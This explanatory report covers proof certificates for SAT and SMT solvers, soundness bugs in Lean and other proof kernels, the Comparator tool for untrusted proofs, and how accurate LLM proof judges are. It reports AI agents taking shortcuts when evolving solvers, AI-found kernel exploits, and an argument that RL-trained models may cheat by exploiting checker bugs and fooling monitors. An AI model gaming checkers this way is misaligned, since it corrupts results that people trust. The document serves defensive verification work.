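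An AI can therefore write the search program. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had language-model agents rewrite SAT solvers over 70 rounds, starting from five entries in the 2024 SAT Competition. The best version solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines. In trial runs without fixed rules, the agents tried plausible shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. The researchers therefore tested every new version on problems with known answers, checked each satisfying assignment against the formula, and ran each proof of "unsatisfiable" through an external checker. The system discarded the four versions that failed. A solver that passes can still contain bugs, but any later answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with a proof that somebody can check.

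### How solvers write their proofs

Competition solvers rarely write out resolution steps. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) reports that the format was dropped because such proofs were too complicated to produce and took up too much space. The usual replacement is DRAT. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines a DRAT proof as a list of clauses to add or delete. The proof does not include the reason a clause follows, so the checker has to work that out.

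It does so by *unit propagation*. The checker assumes the new clause is false, looks for any clause that now leaves only one option, and follows the forced values until they contradict each other. For the engineer's miter, the entire DRAT proof can be the three lines "a", "n" and the empty clause. To check the first line, the checker assumes a is 0. Clause 1 then forces d to be 0, clause 4 forces e to be 0, clause 9 forces o to be 0, and clause 16 forces n to be 1. But clause 13 doesn't allow n to be 1 while a is 0, so a must be 1.

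The checker had to find clauses 1, 4, 9, 16 and 13 in the right order. That is easy with 17 clauses and slow with millions. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced LRAT, which numbers the clauses and adds these lists as hints. With letters in place of LRAT's numbered variables, and numbering new clauses from 18 again, the proof for the miter is:

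```
18   a         hints: 1 4 9 16 13
19   n         hints: 18 16 15 10 11 2 5 9
20   (empty)   hints: 18 19 17 7 8 3 6 14 12
```

The checker now only follows the hints. If a hint is wrong, the propagation gets stuck and the checker rejects the proof. Most solvers write DRAT, and a program such as DRAT-trim searches for the hints and adds them. Nobody has to trust this program either. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that it might turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, but this would do no harm because the final checker verifies only the program's output.

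Both formats also allow steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses, as long as they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver might introduce a name for a wire that neither circuit has, say g = b AND c. The clause ¬g ∨ b doesn't follow from the earlier clauses, since g is new, but any solution to those clauses can also satisfy this one by setting g to 0. DRAT's general test, called *RAT* (resolution asymmetric tautology), singles out one condition in the new clause, here ¬g. For every existing clause that contains the opposite condition, the checker joins the rest of that clause to the new one and tests the combination by unit propagation. If every combination passes, changing the value of that one variable repairs any solution to the existing clauses that violates the new one. In this example, no existing clause contains g, so there is nothing to test.

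The checker doesn't need to verify clause deletions, because removing a clause can't make a formula harder to satisfy. If the remaining clauses contradict each other, the full set did too. Solvers include deletions in their proofs to save the checker time and memory.

### Checking the checkers

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that DRAT-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it interpreted −010 as "variable 8 is false" instead of "variable 10 is false". It accepted a one-line "proof" of contradiction for a formula with just two clauses, one that made variable 8 true and one that made variable 10 false. An LRAT checker that comes with DRAT-trim accepted an empty clause with no hints, so it would "verify" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

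LRAT makes it practical to prove a checker correct because the checker doesn't have to search. But such a proof usually concerns an algorithm, and *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) lists three places where bugs can still get in: the tool that turns the algorithm into source code, the code that reads files and prints the result, and the compiler. The paper's checker, cake_lpr, closes all three gaps with CakeML, the verified compiler behind Candle, so its correctness theorem covers the machine code. If cake_lpr reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, then the file it was given contains an unsatisfiable formula, assuming that the hardware and operating system behave as the model describes. The checker may run out of memory and give no verdict, which makes it incomplete but not unsound.

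The SAT Competition has built such checkers into its rules. Solvers in the Main track must print satisfying values if they answer "satisfiable" and write a proof if they answer "unsatisfiable". Entrants choose one of several verified checking pipelines, including cake_lpr, when they register (SAT Competition, *Output Format*, 2026). One wrong answer or incorrect proof disqualifies a solver (SAT Competition, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). In 2024, the organizers counted a problem as unsolved if the checker ran out of time on the proof (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). The same rules apply to AI-generated solvers, though these compete for separate prizes (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). A technique that cannot yet produce proofs has to go in an Experimental track.

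Producing certificates can reduce a solver's performance. The competition does not require proofs of unsatisfiability in the Parallel track, where many processor cores work on each problem. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by the research group behind that track's winner, reports that its solver solved 300 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The Main track's winner, running on one core, solved 276 with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The group also entered a version that checks its reasoning as it runs, and it did much worse. That version also used a different underlying solver, so the result does not show how much of the loss came from the checking.

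### Type checkers

The type checker in a compiler is the formal checker that programmers encounter most often. It examines a program before it runs and rejects it if, for instance, the code divides text by a number. The programmer's type annotations serve as a certificate because they state what each part of the program should produce, so the checker only has to confirm that the parts fit together.

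A *sound* type system guarantees that an accepted program never reaches a point where the language has no rule for what to do next. Robin Milner, who designed LCF, summarized this in 1978 as "well-typed programs cannot go wrong". The usual proof has two parts. *Progress* means a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step. *Preservation* means it stays well typed after each step. Together they ensure that the program never gets stuck, however long it runs.

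An ordinary type checker establishes only a limited property. It accepts the engineer's old circuit, the correct replacement and the incorrect a OR (b AND c), because all three take three bits and return one. Lean's types can express the claim that two circuits agree, but then somebody has to supply a proof. Ordinary type checking requires less work from the programmer and usually takes seconds.

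A type checker also rejects some programs that would run without errors. Suppose a program returns the number 1 if some condition holds and the word "one" otherwise, and then adds 2 to the result. Most type checkers reject this program even if the condition always holds. No checker that always finishes can accept every program that runs without errors and reject all the others. If one could, it could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

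### Proof-carrying code

A compiler normally throws the types away and produces machine code. Anyone who downloads that code must trust the compiler and whoever ran it. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code* in the 1990s to avoid this. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to find out how small the trusted base of such a system could be, and got theirs under 2,700 lines. They cite measurements of 36,000 lines for an earlier proof-carrying code system and 50,000 to 200,000 for Java virtual machines, which also check programs from the internet before running them. They also cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate their own system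 would be expected to have about one, but people can read 2,700 lines closely to look for it.

The theorem to prove is that a program for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. Appel and colleagues stated it by describing in logic how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, with no next state after an illegal instruction or a forbidden memory access. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, which is similar to the type soundness property that a well-typed program never gets stuck. They left some Sparc instructions out of the description, and these have no next state either, so the checker rejects any program that uses one, even if the program is harmless.

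The checker is a small C program that works like a proof assistant's kernel. The proof is a term, and the program confirms that the term's type is the safety theorem. To keep the program small, Appel and colleagues used no libraries and no parser for proofs. The supplier sends each proof as a ready-made data structure in which repeated parts appear only once, because some proofs would otherwise grow exponentially. The proofs are longer than a cleverer format would make them, but the checker does not have to reconstruct anything.

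Most of the trusted lines are in the safety specification, not the checker. The specification has 1,865 lines, including the logic and the description of the Sparc, and more than half of them describe what the instructions do. A mistake there would let the checker accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. So a checker can be made very small, but its specification still has to be long enough to cover the subject.

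### Formal tools without a small core

A tool can follow exact mathematical rules and still have a large trusted base. Many program verifiers rely on an *SMT solver* ("satisfiability modulo theories"), which extends a SAT solver with rules for arithmetic and other subjects. The verifier uses the solver to check whether any input could make the program misbehave. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the verifier accepts the program as correct, usually without requiring a proof. If that result is wrong, the verifier has accepted a faulty program.

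*A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes such a mistake in cvc5, a leading SMT solver. The software company TBTL found it while testing a verifier for cryptographic programs, which do their arithmetic modulo a large prime. In the smallest example TBTL found, cvc5 declared 2x + y = 4 unsatisfiable, although x = 0 and y = 4 is a solution. Part of the solver looks for sums that represent binary numbers, and it read 2x + y as a two-digit binary number with the digits x and y. Such a number is at most 3, so the solver concluded that it could not be 4. But nothing in the formula restricted x and y to 0 and 1, and the code checked for that restriction a few lines too late. The fix moved six lines and went into cvc5 in February 2026. A proof checker would have caught the error when the proof needed x and y to be binary digits.

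cvc5 is no exception. Philipp cites a record of dozens of soundness bugs in z3, the solver behind Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. Philipp had AI agents extend z3 so that it wrote certificates, and had them write two verified checkers for most of these. The checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 questions that Verus asked about 20 program packages, in about as much time as Verus itself had needed. Most of the packages were small examples, and three were the checkers themselves, so this doesn't show how well the method would do on other people's code.

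Producing the certificates can be harder than producing the answers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI agent write an SMT solver for one simple theory. It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, close to z3's 7,500. When they asked for proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers, Lean accepted 285 out of more than 4,000. The rest failed mostly because a tactic failed or time ran out, and they found no incorrect proofs. Competitions reflect this difficulty. SMT-COMP (2026), the annual contest for SMT solvers, has five tracks, none of them for proofs of unsatisfiability. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), which lists results for a related kind of solver, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer there "is not reliable", because the organizers could only check that no other solver had found a solution.

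A certificate also has to address the right question, as with Kaufmann and Saccomani's multipliers. Sundance, a new SMT solver that writes proofs, ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions. Philipp gave it a file that assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. Sundance returned "unsatisfiable" with a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. A verified LRAT checker accepted the proof, which was valid. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original file and confirm that the proof starts from the assumptions still in force.

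Type checkers in widely used compilers can be unsound too. TypeScript's designers chose this deliberately and list a provably sound type system as a non-goal. Rust does aim for soundness. Its type checker tracks how long each reference to memory remains valid, so that ordinary code can't read memory the program has already released. In 2015 a programmer reported a hole in this scheme, and it was still open ten years later. If a function receives a reference to another reference, the compiler assumes that the inner one stays valid at least as long as the outer one. But the compiler also allows a change to the function's type that can remove the part that justified this assumption. A caller can then pass in a short-lived reference and get back one that the compiler treats as valid forever.

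Programmers are unlikely to write such code by accident, and Rust's checks still prevent a great many memory errors. Ralf Jung and colleagues proved in 2018, with Rocq, that the central ideas of Rust's type system are sound. Their proof covers a simplified version of the language, while programmers rely on a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines. Verus reuses parts of that compiler and adds its own translation into queries for z3. Philipp reports that Verus, like Lean, forbids types that contain proofs of their own emptiness, but that routing the definition through another Rust feature gets around this rule. Verus then accepts a proof of a false statement. The error is in the query that Verus sends, so z3 answers it correctly and Philipp's checkers certify the answer.

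## When small kernels have accepted falsehoods

Verus, z3 and cvc5 have large trusted bases, so errors in them are not very surprising. Proof assistants keep their kernels small to avoid such errors, but their kernels have accepted false theorems too. To show that a kernel is unsound, people try to make it accept a proof of *False*, a proposition that by definition has no proof and from which every other statement follows.

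### The record before the summer of 2026

Nearly every well-known proof assistant has had a soundness bug, even HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. Makarius, one of Isabelle's main developers, told users on a mailing list that no prover with the LCF architecture had been completely correct at any time in recent decades. Makarius added that anyone whose work depends on the opposite assumption needs to rethink it.

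Isabelle's best-known case involved circular definitions, such as a proposition defined as its own opposite. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle's test for them missed loops that ran through the definition of a type. A later release fixed this.

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. In 2020 the team behind MetaRocq put the average at about one a year. In one of these bugs, the part of Rocq that runs computations quickly mishandled only data types with more than 255 cases, too many to number with a single byte.

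Lean's record was better for a long time. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Soundness bugs came with features added in Lean 4, including fast arithmetic, a quicker way to read a field from a structure, and support for nested data types.

These histories can't be used to rank the provers, because the number of known bugs depends on how many people have looked for them. Ordinary users rarely encounter a soundness bug. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, Paulson said he had never seen one ruin a piece of work, though he had seen many ruined by unrealistic models and wrong axioms.

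AI has made it much easier to search for proofs of False that a kernel wrongly accepts. In March 2026 an AI-assisted search produced seven such proofs in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, two in the independent Lean checker nanoda and one in Lean4Lean. Human experts did not give the AI equal hints for each system, so the difference between seven and zero is weak evidence about which kernel is safer. By the end of August people had found several proofs of False that Lean's official kernel accepted.

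### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is almost a century old and was still open in the summer of 2026.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof depended on a bug in Lean's kernel, so it settled nothing about the conjecture. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, and the proof was a tongue-in-cheek part of the launch of a company that uses Candle.

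The bug was in the support for nested data types. Suppose a programmer defines a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with a purpose-made type and checks the resulting auxiliary definition instead. Some types have a parameter that none of their contents mention. When such a type was nested inside another, the auxiliary definition omitted the parameter, so the kernel never checked it. A proof could put a nonsensical expression there and use it to reach a contradiction. In a post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura attributed the bug to a mistake in the program and found no flaw in Lean's logic.

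Ordinary source code could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's elaborator checks the parameter. Kumar's proof used a *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean and builds definitions, to pass the malformed definition directly to the kernel. The kernel should still have rejected the definition, because its checks are supposed to be reliable no matter what code produced the proof.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older version had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The official kernel never examined the senseless expression in Kumar's proof, and the old nanoda examined it but accepted it because of this bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen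 the report about nanoda.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a new release came out the same day.

### What a second kernel adds

If two kernels failed independently and at random, each accepting one bad proof in a million, both would accept about one bad proof in a trillion. This estimate applies to accidents such as a flipped bit in memory, but not to an author who deliberately builds one proof to get past both kernels. The second kernel still makes that attack harder, because the author must find a bug in each kernel that the same proof can exploit. It helps only those who keep it up to date. In The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the developers urge anyone who may receive malicious proofs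 to update nanoda along with Lean.

In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs, found by the company's internal models, that made it possible to prove False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) summarizes them. Each required a deliberately constructed input, and a second kernel would have helped with two of them.

One bug came from a record the kernel kept, for speed, of expressions it had already found equal. The kernel's equality test can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The record joined such chains, so the result for A and C depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A crafted definition could make the same comparison succeed at one point and fail at another. An OpenAI agent turned this into two exploits, both of which nanoda rejects.

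Another bug was in the code that manages Lean's memory, outside the kernel's logic. Lean counts how many places use each object so that it knows when to delete the object. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory an attacker could make it overflow, corrupt the memory and get a proof of False accepted. Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't use that code. GMP, the third-party library Lean uses for large numbers, posed a similar risk. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) warns that GMP versions before 6.3.0 can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2.

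The remaining bug was in how the kernel determines whether an expression is a proposition, which it must do because it treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable. It classified certain malformed expressions as non-propositions when it should have stopped with an error, and this disabled a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, although its developer had written it separately in another language. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have this bug, which is odd because it follows the C++ code so closely that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Lean4Lean did share the Collatz bug. Evidently, whether two kernels were written separately is only a rough guide to which bugs they share.

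### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Lean can accept a false theorem for reasons other than a fault in the kernel. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Anthropic later announced a complete Lean proof of 13 million lines. The security company Trail of Bits then produced a version that fits in a screenshot, with the tick marks that Lean's editor shows beside an accepted theorem. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick.

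The proof used `native_decide`, the command Kaufmann and Saccomani used as a shortcut with their multipliers. It runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. This is safe only if the compiled code for a function always agrees with the function's logical definition. A compiler bug could break that agreement, and so could an error in the separate, faster implementations that Lean's libraries give some functions for compiled code.

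For one function that extracts part of a text, the logical definition and the compiled code disagreed on an extreme input. The definition gave an empty text, while the code returned the whole text. Together, the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly here, since it accepts any properly formed axiom. The trick is visible in the list of axioms, which includes Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for every calculation of this kind, so a reader can see how many there are and which theorems depend on them. Checking the axioms would not have exposed the Collatz "disproof", because a proof that exploits a kernel bug needs no extra axiom.

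Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review method. Within about 90 minutes of the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for the part that could corrupt memory, and the fix was merged after roughly three hours. Another developer removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Judging a proof from an untrusted author

A hostile proof can do more than exploit a kernel bug. Lean lets a file change its own notation, so a line that reads like a famous theorem may state something trivial. Lean also runs code from the file while processing it, and that code could tamper with the Lean installation on the user's disk. Comparator, the sandboxed checking tool for untrusted proofs, guards against both. Lean's developers built it for the AIMO competitions, which have AI systems solve mathematical problems. Lean's *Comparator* lays out how it works:

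1. The person judging the proof writes a *challenge file* that contains the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be. Nobody may open the submission in Lean on that computer beforehand, since its code could alter the challenge.
2. Comparator has Lean process the challenge and the submission, each in a sandbox that lets the code write to little besides the project's build folder.
3. Another program, also in a sandbox, exports the results as plain data, a list of definitions, theorems and proof terms. Data cannot run, so the submission's code has no influence from here on.
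4. Comparator checks that the theorem in the submission is identical to the one in the challenge, along with every definition that the theorem uses.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
6. It passes the exported definitions and proofs to the kernel.

A change of notation fails at the fourth step, the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fails at the fifth, and a theorem that some code got past the kernel fails at the sixth. The export also lets Comparator avoid loading the files that Lean normally uses to store processed proofs, because Lean copies those files straight into memory, where a forged one could do damage.

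Comparator does not protect users who leave part of the question open. Suppose a challenge has a blank meant for "True" or "False" and requires a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A submission can put the Riemann hypothesis itself in the blank and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Every check passes, so somebody has to look at what went into the blank.

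The Collatz bug also got through Comparator, because the bug was in the kernel that Comparator's last step relied on. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference had Comparator use only Lean's official kernel. The manual now tells users to add the option `--paranoid`, which runs several kernels, in hostile situations. It has also added "unaligned AI" to its list of high-risk cases, which used to contain only proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Lean comes with five kernels for this purpose: the official one, nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust). The manual describes the last two as verified.

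Even several kernels can accept a falsehood if they all share a bug. The sandbox also has a known weakness. Comparator's documentation gives a workaround, and the developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix the problem.

### Turning bugs into tests

Breitner (2026) first announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean checkers on shared tests, in January 2026. A month later it had five checkers, three of which (the official kernel, Lean4Lean and nanoda) could pass every test it then contained, though not all at the same time. All three turned out that year to have soundness bugs, so a perfect score shows only that a kernel avoids the mistakes people have already thought to test for.

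The list of those mistakes grows with every discovery. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* checks for the gap behind the Collatz case. Its *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that exploits the record of equal expressions. Official releases from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 accepted that proof. The current kernel rejects it, but two lesser-known checkers, rpylean and nyaya, still accept it. Anyone who writes a new kernel can now test it against all the known ways of fooling the old ones.

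The Arena gives no correct answer for thirty other tests and leaves them out of the scores. In most of these cases nanoda reaches a verdict, but the published results don't show whether it is correct. No written definition of Lean's logic settles every such case, and in practice the official kernel's behavior has often served as the definition.

### What people could do once they knew

Each of these failures could be traced to a particular line of code. Gopinathan could reduce Kumar's proof to the contradiction alone, and the developers could find and add the missing check. A full review followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, two of which could have affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel. Others only made the kernel stricter.

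The developers kept adding safeguards after that. The kernel generates rules for reasoning about the members of each new data type. It used to install these rules without checking them, but now it checks them. The check makes the kernel longer, but the extra code can only reject definitions, so a mistake in it might block a valid proof but wouldn't let in a false one.

A repaired kernel can recheck old proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that version 4.35.0 accepts the Arena's whole copy of Mathlib, so none of those theorems depended on the bugs the developers had fixed by then. The same check works for a single theorem proved years ago, provided the proof still exists and runs in the new version. Rechecking doesn't protect against undiscovered bugs, but the proofs can be checked again when someone finds one.

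### Does too much sit in the kernel?

Paulson responded to the Collatz case with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. Isabelle and HOL Light construct their data types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few simple axioms. A bug in that code makes the construction fail or produces a true but unintended theorem. Lean and Rocq have the rules for data types and recursion inside the kernel, where a bug can let a false theorem through. Paulson connects this choice with proof terms, since the systems that keep proofs as objects are the ones that seem to need such large kernels.

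Defenders of the larger kernels reply that these kernels do more. Lean and Rocq can settle many questions by running a recursive function inside the kernel, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of a long calculation with its basic rules. A stored proof of all those steps could become enormous. Users of Lean and Rocq also like to write programs and prove things about them in the same language.

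The bugs of 2026 mostly support Paulson. The Collatz bug came from the handling of nested data types, and OpenAI's exploits of the equality record made the kernel generate faulty rules for a data type. But a smaller kernel running on the same memory-management code would have been just as vulnerable to the overflowing counter. Paulson also admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs and that "a new and monstrous bug" may turn up tomorrow.

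Breitner has been developing lean-inductive-models, a program that translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones so that a checker for a simpler logic can examine them. Lean's users would keep the features they like but have to trust fewer of its rules. The program already catches both exploits of the equality record.

### A bet on the next false proof

Max von Hippel, who works in formal methods and computer security, has bet a Lean metaprogrammer at the Mathlib Initiative $256 that, within a year of the bet, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator and turns out to be flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement. For von Hippel to win, experts must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time discussing it. The loser pays the winner's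 chosen charity.

Von Hippel argues that theorem proving suits reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results, because a proof checker can give out the rewards automatically. Models trained this way often learn to cheat, and they could do so by exploiting a bug in the checker. Von Hippel points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found their Lean bugs because researchers asked them to or while trying to earn rewards. The history of computer security is another reason for pessimism, since attackers have even exploited the physics of memory chips. A model that had learned to fool both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably fool people too.

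The metaprogrammer expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but doubts that a cheat could fool experts who examined it for two days. Such tricks tend to be brittle. When someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel, and an automatic tool could run this test on every definition in a suspicious proof. Code that interferes with Lean's inner workings must also call distinctive functions, which a text search can find. Comparator's exported file contains no runnable code, so experts can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it however they like.

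Each of them can cite the Collatz case. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and the bug report, which is longer than the bet requires. But human reviewers and Anthropic's model Claude both identified the proof as a cheat. The reviewers had good reason to be suspicious, because hardly anyone expects the Collatz conjecture to be false. A false proof of something mathematicians already believe would attract less scrutiny.

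The size of a proof may matter more than the cleverness of an exploit hidden in it. The metaprogrammer thinks experts can audit a small exploit in a small file quite well, but worries about one buried in 100 million lines, which an AI can easily produce. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 13 million lines, is already too long for anyone to read. For proofs of that size, people have to rely on automatic tests to find the parts they should inspect.

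## How accurate learned judges are

Most of the work that people want judged is never written in a form that a kernel can check. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, students answer exam questions by hand, and research papers contain claims about experiments that nobody has tried to state in Lean. A learned judge can accept all of this as written. But it has no rules that guarantee soundness, so people can only find out how often it is wrong by comparing its verdicts with those of experts.

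### From submission to score

A language model acting as a judge receives a prompt containing the problem, the submission and marking instructions. The prompt may also include a reference solution and a marking scheme that says what each part is worth. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a score or a verdict. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each judge an olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof. The judge had to score the proof 0 (incorrect), 1 (partly correct), 6 (almost correct) or 7 (correct), and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

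A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same judge can give the same proof different scores. One remedy is to ask several times and average the scores. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) tests this on 90 proofs that people had graded. When a small model, Nemotron, scored each proof once, its scores had a correlation of 0.563 with the human grades, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Averaging five scores per proof raised the correlation to 0.726.

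Repeating a judgment doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time, so a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two recent models judge research submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. But on some of the decisions Astra failed every submission, which would make it consistent there even if it was often wrong.

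A panel of different models can help where the models make different mistakes, and its designer chooses how many must accept. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research ability in theoretical computer science, gives a cheap model the correct proof, has it judge a candidate proof four times, and requires three acceptances. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a similar test, withholds the correct proof and requires at least two votes to pass. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if one in ten accepted proofs were wrong, a review of ten would still find no errors about a third of the time.

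Developers can also train a model specifically for judging. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on about 2,000 proofs that experts had marked up and some 1,200 flawed proofs that other models had repaired. They rewarded the judge for giving the experts' reasons as well as their verdict. The finished system judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favorable. On 94 proofs held back from training, it accepted 15.0% of the invalid ones, down from 48.4% for the original model. It rejected 20.6% of the valid ones, slightly fewer than the original model did.

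### Counting two kinds of mistake

Grayzel's main test shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. It used 1,000 AI-written proofs, of which human experts had passed 341. A program that rejected every proof would match the experts' verdicts 65.9% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. The program that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0. Grayzel's strictest panel passed 310 proofs and agreed with the experts on 87.9% of all the proofs. Two graders who passed 31% and 34.1% of the proofs at random would agree about 56% of the time, so the panel's kappa is (0.879 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560), or about 0.725.

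Kappa still mixes false acceptances with false rejections. The next table separates them for three inexpensive open models and two ways of combining them, using counts that Grayzel reports or that follow from the reported rates:

| Judge | False acceptances, out of 659 failing proofs | False rejections, out of 341 passing proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 (28%) | 16 (5%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 (18%) | 38 (11%) |
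| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 (10%) | 64 (19%) |
| Majority of the three | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) |
| All three must pass | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) |

Requiring all three models to accept a proof, rather than a majority of them, removed more than half of the false acceptances but more than doubled the false rejections. The human grader had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that the unanimous panel accepted. That share would be higher if fewer of the submitted proofs were correct.

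Some of these mistakes are borderline. In 32 of the panel's 45 false acceptances, the expert had given a 4 or a 5, scores the judges weren't allowed to use. Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing anyone's verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the panel on 18.

The ranking of the models did not carry over to other proofs. On ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs of the same kind, Gemma went from the worst kappa of the three to the best, and DeepSeek went from best to worst. Requiring unanimity still traded one kind of mistake for the other. Anyone choosing a judge can therefore rely on unanimity to make it stricter, but should test the models on the kind of work they will judge.

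### Written proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges without giving them a reference solution, which would have made judging easier. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models scored lower mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. When they failed, they typically either repeated a faulty step and approved it, or filled a gap with their own argument and then treated the proof as complete.

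The prompt strongly affected accuracy. One that demanded a strict check of every step cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began rejecting correct proofs. Another made use of the second failing by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Naik and colleagues also combined twelve calls to a small model, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with specialized ones, and required eight votes to accept a proof. With this method, some small models matched the large ones.

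Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtler errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 submissions graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

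Some of the judges consistently graded too generously. Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 points too many on average when asked once, and taking the most common of 16 answers only reduced the excess to 2.15 points. Ospanov and colleagues nearly eliminated this bias by having the model argue for each possible grade and then judge which argument was fairest, although its agreement with experts remained low.

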